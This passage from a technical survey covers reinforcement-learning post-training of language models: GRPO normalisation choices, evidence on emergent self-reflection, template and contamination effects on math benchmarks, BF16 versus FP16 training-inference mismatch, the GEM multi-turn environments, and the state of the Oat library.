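DAPO's rule gives every token in a group the same weight, so a long wrong answer no longer gets a lighter penalty per token than a short one. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares several such rules on Qwen3-1.7B and reports that wrong answers were much longer than correct ones under GRPO's rule. Some of that gap is probably not due to GRPO, since hard questions produce both long answers and mistakes.

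Researchers still disagree about dividing by the standard deviation. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) drops the division from every method it tests, because dividing shifted the mix of answers the policy settled on when rewards depended on the rest of the group. The size of the shift varied with group size. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) gives another reason to drop the division when a reward model supplies the scores. If all the responses in a group are about equally good, the differences between their scores are mostly noise, and dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies that noise. Removing the division improved the quality and variety of responses, but it made little difference when the reward came from an exact right-or-wrong check.

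*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), by contrast, argues that the division improves stability. *GDPO* (2026) reports an experiment that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for output format. Averaged over five runs, 76% of outputs had the correct format with the division, and none did without it. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 questions, GRPO improved on the hardest ones, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. The choice seems to matter little for accuracy on ordinary mathematics questions with a single right-or-wrong reward. It can matter a lot with noisy or multiple rewards, and the best choice depends on the reward.

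### Self-reflection before training

In a February 2025 pilot study, *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues asked whether self-reflection emerges during reinforcement learning. They gave 500 MATH questions to several base models, sampled eight responses to each question at each of ten levels of randomness, and searched the 40,000 responses per model for words such as "recheck" and "rethink". They found such words in every model family except Llama 3, before any reinforcement learning.

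Much of this reflection did not help. Sometimes the model confirmed a correct answer or fixed a wrong one, but in other cases it changed a correct answer to a wrong one or repeated itself without making progress. The pilot calls the unhelpful kinds *superficial self-reflection* and reports that most reflection words from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B appeared in wrong responses. That count is weak evidence on its own, because most of the model's responses were wrong whether it reflected or not. With the same prompt format, it correctly answered only 33% of the questions in MATH500, a standard test set.

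The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in Oat on Countdown, a game where players combine three or four numbers to reach a target. A response scored 0 if the program couldn't read the answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 1 for a correct answer in the right format. For the first 88 steps, the model mainly learned the format and stopped producing long, unfinished responses, so the average length fell. After that, it scored higher by trying more combinations, and the length rose again. The reward design caused this fall and rise, which others had interpreted as the arrival of insight.

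The pilot had not tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained. In March, Liu and colleagues ran it and found that it too wrote things like "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero reflected more often. But when they sampled 100 responses to each question on which it had reflected, the reflective responses were no more accurate than the others for nearly half of the questions. The base model probably picked up the habit from its pretraining data. According to DeepSeek's supplement, that data contained many reasoning traces, and some of its web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models.

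### Whether training adds to it

Reflection can still increase during training, substantially so in some models. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models with GRPO and used GPT-4o to identify behaviors in the responses because they found keywords unreliable. In Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking rose from nearly 0% of responses to about 50%. Verification also rose three- to fourfold in Llama-3.1-8B, where the pilot had found no reflection. In Qwen2.5-7B and 32B, where reflection was present from the start, the behaviors barely changed. The pilot's main conclusion, that there may be no aha moment, therefore applies largely to Qwen2.5, the family that most early replications used.

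DeepSeek reports that the number of reflective words in R1-Zero's output rose five- to sevenfold during training. Longer responses could explain this increase, because the list includes common words like "but" and "however", and the responses that Liu and colleagues measured had grown eightfold. The count for "wait" is harder to explain by length alone, because the word was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

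More reflection does not always improve a model's answers. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, described "Oops moments" in which a Qwen2.5-32B model trained with DAPO reached the correct answer, double-checked it and changed it to a wrong one.

### Templates and pretraining

Researchers usually wrap a question in a *template*, a fixed text that tells the model to reason step by step or sets up a conversation with an assistant. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks with different templates. It averaged 0.0% with the R1-Zero template, 26.5% with Qwen's own, and 38.2% with the bare question. That last score is about 60% higher than the 23.8% it got from the traditional method of showing four solved examples first. (The paper prints the untemplated model's score on one of these benchmarks, the AIME 2024 exam, as 0.2%. This must be a misprint for 20.0%, since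 the average works out only with that figure.)

Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained these models on questions joined directly to their answers. A bare question would then resemble the pretraining text, and adding a template would reduce that resemblance. Measuring improvement from the lower score with a template makes reinforcement learning look more powerful than it is, because some of the gain only recovers performance lost to the template. Their own 7B model rose 24.9 points, from 26.5% with Qwen's template to 51.4% after training, but deleting the template gives 11.7 of those points without any training.

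They also varied the training questions for the 1.5B model. With the poorly matched R1-Zero template, the model needed a broad set of questions to do well. With Qwen's template, training on grade-school problems much easier than the test gave the best result and nearly doubled the score. Such easy problems can hardly have taught the model competition mathematics, so the training probably strengthened skills it already had.

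In a test on Llama-3.2-3B, the gains from reinforcement learning with Dr. GRPO depended heavily on pretraining. The plain model's average score rose from 3.3% to 6.8%, while that of a version with further pretraining on mathematical text rose from 6.0% to 14.8%. Liu and colleagues then continued pretraining that second version on joined questions and answers. Its average was 0.1% before reinforcement learning and 20.7% afterwards, above the 17.1% of Meta's own instruction-tuned model. A base model's initial score can thus be a poor guide to how well it will learn. Because the last version had also seen more mathematics, the test doesn't separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of the extra data.

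### The AIME record

Liu and colleagues combined these findings in Oat-Zero-7B, which they made by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Dr. GRPO on the harder MATH questions, using Qwen's template, for 27 hours on eight A100 GPUs. The model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, an American competition for strong high-school students, and they called this a new state of the art for 7B models trained from a base model.

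Oat-Zero's 43.3% on AIME 2024 is 13 correct answers out of 30, from a single run with *greedy decoding*, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. PRIME-Zero-7B, a competing model trained from the same base model, solved five. But PRIME-Zero averaged 55.9% on the other four benchmarks and Oat-Zero averaged 53.5%, so Oat-Zero's claim to the record depended on the eight additional AIME questions it solved.

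Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested the model with random sampling, averaging ten runs on each AIME exam and three on the larger benchmarks:

| | Oat-Zero-7B, original | Oat-Zero-7B, retest | Base model, retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 43.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% |
| AIME 2025 | – | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| MATH500 | 80.0% | 79.4% | 64.3% |
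| Minerva Math | 30.1% | 34.4% | 17.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 41.0% | 43.8% | 29.0% |

In the retest, Oat-Zero lost its AIME record to LIMR, another model trained from the same base, which averaged 30.7%, although the gap is within the variation between runs. Oat-Zero's results on the larger benchmarks stayed the same or improved, so training had clearly raised its scores there. On AIME 2025, which took place after Qwen2.5's release, training brought no gain.

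Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute the difference between the two exams to overfitting. Another possible cause is that Qwen2.5 had seen some of the older test questions during pretraining. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each question and checked whether it could write the rest word for word. It did so for 54.6% of MATH500 and 20% of AIME 2024, but for none of AIME 2025 or of a newer benchmark, LiveMathBench. Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8% of MATH500.

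This undermines the MATH500 result more than the one on Minerva Math, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only 0.4% of the questions and Oat-Zero still doubled the base model's score. But *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that Minerva scores also shift sharply when Qwen2.5-Math-7B is trained with rewards that don't depend on whether answers are correct. A gain on Minerva could come partly from learning how to present an answer.

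Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards steadily improved its accuracy, beyond what the base model could reach. Random rewards, which had raised its MATH500 score, produced no reliable gain.

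## Later research with Oat and who uses it

In October 2025 Oat's developers turned to a weakness in the actor-learner design. The actor runs vLLM and the learner runs DeepSpeed, and the two programs give the same token slightly different probabilities even when their weights are identical. This *training-inference mismatch* affects other libraries too, because most also pair a fast text generator with separate training software.

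### Where the mismatch comes from

Computers round to a limited number of digits at each step, so the order of operations affects the result. vLLM generates a response one token at a time, while the learner processes all the response's tokens in parallel, and the two add numbers in different orders.

Let $\mu$ be the actor's probabilities and $\pi$ the learner's. The responses come from $\mu$, but the policy gradient in the previous section assumes that they come from $\pi$. Small differences between the two compound over a response because its tokens' probabilities multiply. If $\pi$ made each of 5,000 tokens 0.1% more likely than $\mu$ did, the whole response would be 148 times as likely. Real differences partly cancel, but the mismatch still affects long responses more than short ones.

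A common correction, *importance sampling*, multiplies the contribution of each response or token by $\pi/\mu$. Developers usually cap large ratios or discard the responses that have them, because a few can dominate a batch. A second problem remains, because training optimises the model as the learner computes it, but users will run the finished model in software like vLLM.

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, proposed to shrink the rounding errors themselves by changing the number format. Most developers train in BF16, which has 16 bits: one for the sign, 8 for the exponent, which sets the size of the number, and 7 for the fraction. The older FP16 format has 5 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits. Between 1 and 2, BF16 can represent $2^7=128$ steps of about 0.0078, and FP16 $2^{10}=1{,}024$ steps of about 0.00098. Suppose that two programs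 add 1, 0.003 and 0.003 in different orders and round after each addition:

| | BF16 | FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| (1 + 0.003) + 0.003 | 1 | 1.0059 |
| 1 + (0.003 + 0.003) | 1.0078 | 1.0059 |

In BF16, the first program loses both small numbers, and the two programs give different answers. In FP16, they give the same answer, which is close to the true value of 1.006.

In exchange, FP16 has a narrower range. Its largest value is about 66,000, against $3.4\times10^{38}$ for BF16, and it starts to lose precision below $6.1\times10^{-5}$, where many gradients lie. Training software usually compensates by multiplying the loss by a large number before computing the gradients, then dividing the gradients by the same number. If a gradient overflows, the software skips that update and lowers the multiplier.

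### The FP16 experiments

Qi and colleagues first measured the mismatch without any training. They had a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, generate 32 responses to each question from two mathematics competitions, then used DeepSpeed to recompute the responses' probabilities with the same weights. For whole responses, the mismatch was about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16. The model answered about equally well in both formats, so any benefit from FP16 had to come from training.

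The training test uses 1,460 MATH questions that a sound algorithm should be able to master. The model answered every MATH question 40 times, and the test includes only those it got right between 20% and 80% of the time. A method passes if its accuracy on these same questions settles above about 95%. The test therefore shows whether training works, but gives little evidence of whether the model generalises.

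They ran it in both Oat and verl, a widely used library that began at ByteDance. In BF16, Dr. GRPO peaked at 84% in Oat and 73% in verl, then collapsed. Correcting the ratio for each token raised the peaks to 88% and 82% but only delayed the collapse. Correcting it for whole responses and discarding those with a ratio above 3 kept training stable, but learning was slow and stopped at 95%. FP16 reached 99%, and even a plain policy gradient with importance sampling in FP16 beat every BF16 method. On AIME 2024, FP16 scored 39%, against 34% for the slow but stable BF16 method. With FP16, the choice of algorithm made almost no difference.

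One more run supports the idea that the mismatch caused the collapses. Training stayed stable with BF16 in the learner and 32-bit FP32 in the actors, although generation took nearly three times as long. FP16 also did better than BF16 on a 14-billion-parameter model, on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model (which sends each token through only some of its parts), and on a Llama-based model whose BF16 run became unstable after about 150 steps.

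### Replications and disputes

Other groups have confirmed that FP16 reduces the mismatch. On Qwen3-4B, *Relax* (2026) reports a 7.7-fold reduction and a faster start, though the final reward was nearly the same in both formats. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a significant reduction on Qwen3-8B. Unsloth's *FP16 vs BF16 for RL* reports much smaller gradients in FP16, but it also describes a bug in an attention routine on A100 GPUs, which Qi and colleagues used for their main test. If the bug affected their runs, the number format may not fully explain their results.

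It is less clear that FP16 prevents collapse. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 base models in verl, and an FP16 run collapsed much as BF16 had. A lower learning rate kept the mismatch small, so they used a schedule that starts halving the learning rate some time after responses suddenly get longer. This stabilised training in both formats. They suspect that training moves the weights into a region where small numerical differences have larger effects.

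*Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from NVIDIA, used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and the same 1,460 questions. BF16 training collapsed only when certain compiler optimisations in vLLM were on, and turning them off slowed each step by less than 2%. FP16 still learned faster after the researchers made the two programs' probabilities identical to the last bit, so the mismatch can't fully explain its advantage.

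They attribute the rest to *weight sticking*. The optimiser keeps a precise FP32 copy of the weights, but the actors and the learner's calculations use a 16-bit copy, where rounding can erase a small update. A typical weight in this model is about 0.025. It has to move by $6.1\times10^{-5}$ before the BF16 copy changes, but only by $7.6\times10^{-6}$ in FP16. Each update moves it by roughly $10^{-6}$, so the copy changes after about 61 updates in the same direction in BF16 and 8 in FP16. After the first four updates, 1.16% of the weights had changed in BF16 and 9.21% in FP16.

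Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, found the same effect in other models and estimated that the actor's policy lags 50 to 150 steps behind the optimiser's. Both papers recommend *stochastic rounding*, which rounds up or down at random with probabilities that make the average correct. In NVIDIA's experiments, this let models trained in BF16 learn as fast as those trained in FP16.

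FP16 may also work poorly for very large models. In preliminary runs on a 397-billion-parameter model, Nazemi and colleagues saw frequent overflows even with a small loss multiplier, and each overflow wasted a batch of responses. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) compares FP16 with a more careful version of BF16 on an 8-billion-parameter model and keeps BF16, with a few sensitive operations in FP32. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* instead makes the two programs' arithmetic match exactly, which it demonstrates on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. FP16 is still easy to try at the sizes Qi and colleagues tested, but their claim that BF16 is the root cause of the instability now looks too strong.

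### GEM and credit for individual turns

The experiments described so far ended as soon as the model had answered. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of environments where a model can act, see the result and act again. The model can play text games, run Python code, search for information or work in a computer terminal. GEM's interface closely follows OpenAI's Gym, which gave earlier reinforcement learning research a common set of tasks. The model sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward.

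GRPO doesn't fit this setting well because it needs several responses to the same situation. Every turn of a game creates a new situation, and sampling a group at each one would make the number of branches grow exponentially. Researchers therefore often treat the whole interaction as one action and give all its turns the same advantage. If a player in a number-guessing game narrows the range sensibly, wastes three turns on repeated guesses and then wins, the wasted turns get as much credit as the good ones.

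Liu and colleagues instead start from REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method from 1992, and calculate a *return* for each turn $t$:

$$G_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T-1}\gamma^{k-t}r_k,$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at turn $k$, $T$ is the number of turns and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. Their addition, return batch normalization (ReBN), subtracts the mean return of all the turns in the batch and divides by the standard deviation:

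$$A_t=\frac{G_t-\mathrm{mean}(\mathbf G)}{\mathrm{std}(\mathbf G)}.$$

For example, a batch might contain two games from the same starting position, one won in three turns and the other in five, each with a reward of 1 at the end and $\gamma=0.9$. Both games have the same total reward, so GRPO gives each an advantage of zero and the policy learns nothing. ReBN gives the winning turn of each game an advantage of 1.30, the first turn of the short game −0.35, and the first turn of the long game −1.69, so the policy learns to avoid the slow opening more strongly.

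But the short game's opening also gets a negative score, only because its reward was two turns away. ReBN compares turns from different stages of a game, so early moves can look worse than they were. PPO's second network, the *critic*, can avoid this by predicting the return from each situation, if its predictions are accurate.

Normalising also helps when rewards are only 0 or 1. In plain REINFORCE, a failed attempt has a return of zero and no effect on the policy, whereas ReBN penalises the actions that led to it. Without ReBN, models with access to tools did not learn to use them, although they tried them often at first. Scoring failures as −1 did not reliably solve this. It did not increase the use of Python on mathematics problems, and it led to too many searches on general questions.

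Liu and colleagues used Oat to compare GRPO, PPO, plain REINFORCE and REINFORCE with ReBN in eight environments. GRPO did reasonably well on the three single-turn reasoning tasks but fell behind in games such as Sudoku and number guessing, where rewards arrive during play. PPO got the highest return in Sudoku, the longest and most complex game, but did poorly in Minesweeper, probably because its critic did not learn to predict well. ReBN clearly improved on plain REINFORCE. Liu and colleagues describe it as better than or comparable to PPO and GRPO in every environment, although PPO beat it in Sudoku. ReBN achieved these results without a critic, which makes it a sensible first choice.

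A separate experiment shows the effect of discounting on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which had to guess a number from 1 to 50 and learned after each guess whether the target was higher or lower. With $\gamma=0.999$, a win on the tenth turn is worth 0.991 at the outset, almost as much as a win on the fifth, which is worth 0.996. In the published example, the model used up ten turns and repeated a guess. With $\gamma=0.9$, the values are 0.39 and 0.66, and the model learned binary search, which halves the remaining range each time. Liu and colleagues give the optimum as $\log_2 50$, or about 5.6 turns, but perfect binary search averages 4.9 and never needs more than six, so a model averaging 5.6 could still improve.

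### Training with LoRA

Oat gained support for LoRA (low-rank adaptation) in the same month. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed, trains two small matrices for each large one, and adds their product to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full training adjusts 16.8 million numbers. LoRA with a rank of 32 adjusts 262,144, or 1.6% as many, so the optimiser needs much less memory.

According to the *OAT* documentation, which gives no scores, reinforcement learning with LoRA performed comparably to full fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues provide some further evidence that LoRA can work. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH with rank 32, and training was stable in FP16 but collapsed after roughly 600 steps in BF16.

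### Projects that have used Oat

The clearest example of a larger system built on the library is SPIRAL, whose training framework "builds on Oat" (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025). A single model plays both sides of tic-tac-toe, simplified poker and a negotiation game, and learns from who wins, so its opponent improves as it does. Because the first player may have an advantage, SPIRAL subtracts from each reward the running average for that role in that game. Without this step, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning.

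Training on the three games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%, although the games contained no benchmark questions. Fine-tuning on 25,000 games played by a stronger model gave 39.7%. Training on the games raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, by only 2.0 points. Some of Qwen3-4B-Base's larger gain may therefore come from learning to present its answers properly, as in some of the mathematics experiments.

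Zichen Liu, Wee Sun Lee and Min Lin, three of Oat's original authors, also worked on SPIRAL, GEM and the FP16 study. Their co-authors came from several other institutions, including Northeastern University, the University of Washington and Oxford, so people outside Sea AI Lab have helped produce research with Oat. But none of these projects is evidence that a group unconnected to Oat's developers has chosen to use it.

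Compatibility with Oat is even weaker evidence of its use. GEM comes with example scripts for Oat, verl, OpenRLHF, ROLL and RL2, and its training curves look similar in all five, so a researcher can use GEM without installing Oat. Oat's documentation also lists its adopters under one heading, as projects "built (or integrated)" with the library.

### Upkeep and current alternatives

Public interest in Oat has grown. The repository had 338 stars (bookmarks) and 23 forks (copies of the code under other accounts) in May 2025. By April 2026 it had 647 stars and 63 forks, according to Sea AI Lab's GitHub page (sail-sg). The code for the Dr. GRPO paper had about 1,200 stars by then, so the research has attracted more attention than the library. Neither count measures how many people train models with Oat.

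Development has slowed. The piwheels page for the *oat-llm* package lists 22 releases between October 2024 and August 2025, three of which were later withdrawn. Version 0.2.4 was still the newest on PyPI, the standard source of Python packages, in late November 2026. In April, the repository had last been updated on 29 January.

The installation instructions also require vLLM 0.8.4, as they did in May 2025. By November 2026 vLLM had reached version 0.33, according to Nazemi and colleagues. Anyone training a model that needs a newer vLLM would have to change that requirement and fix whatever breaks.

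The main alternatives now offer many of the same features. Like Oat, OpenRLHF combines vLLM and DeepSpeed, and Oat's developers credit it with contributing to their library. TRL supports online DPO as well as reinforcement learning, and its maintainers have been working on the same precision problems. Hugging Face's *defeating the trainer generator precision mismatch in trl* describes how, when the trainer ran in FP32, a model failed to learn even the trivial task of writing as little as possible.

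Verl has a stronger record than Oat with larger models. Nazemi and colleagues used it on 64 GPUs for models of up to 30 billion parameters, and Qi and colleagues chose it over Oat for an experiment with a 30-billion-parameter model. Gao and Gao examined weight rounding in six open-source libraries, including verl, TRL and OpenRLHF but not Oat.

Oat is still useful for research on which responses to compare, because researchers can test a new selection rule against SEA, APL and XPO in one small codebase. For projects that need recent models or many GPUs, verl is the safer choice.
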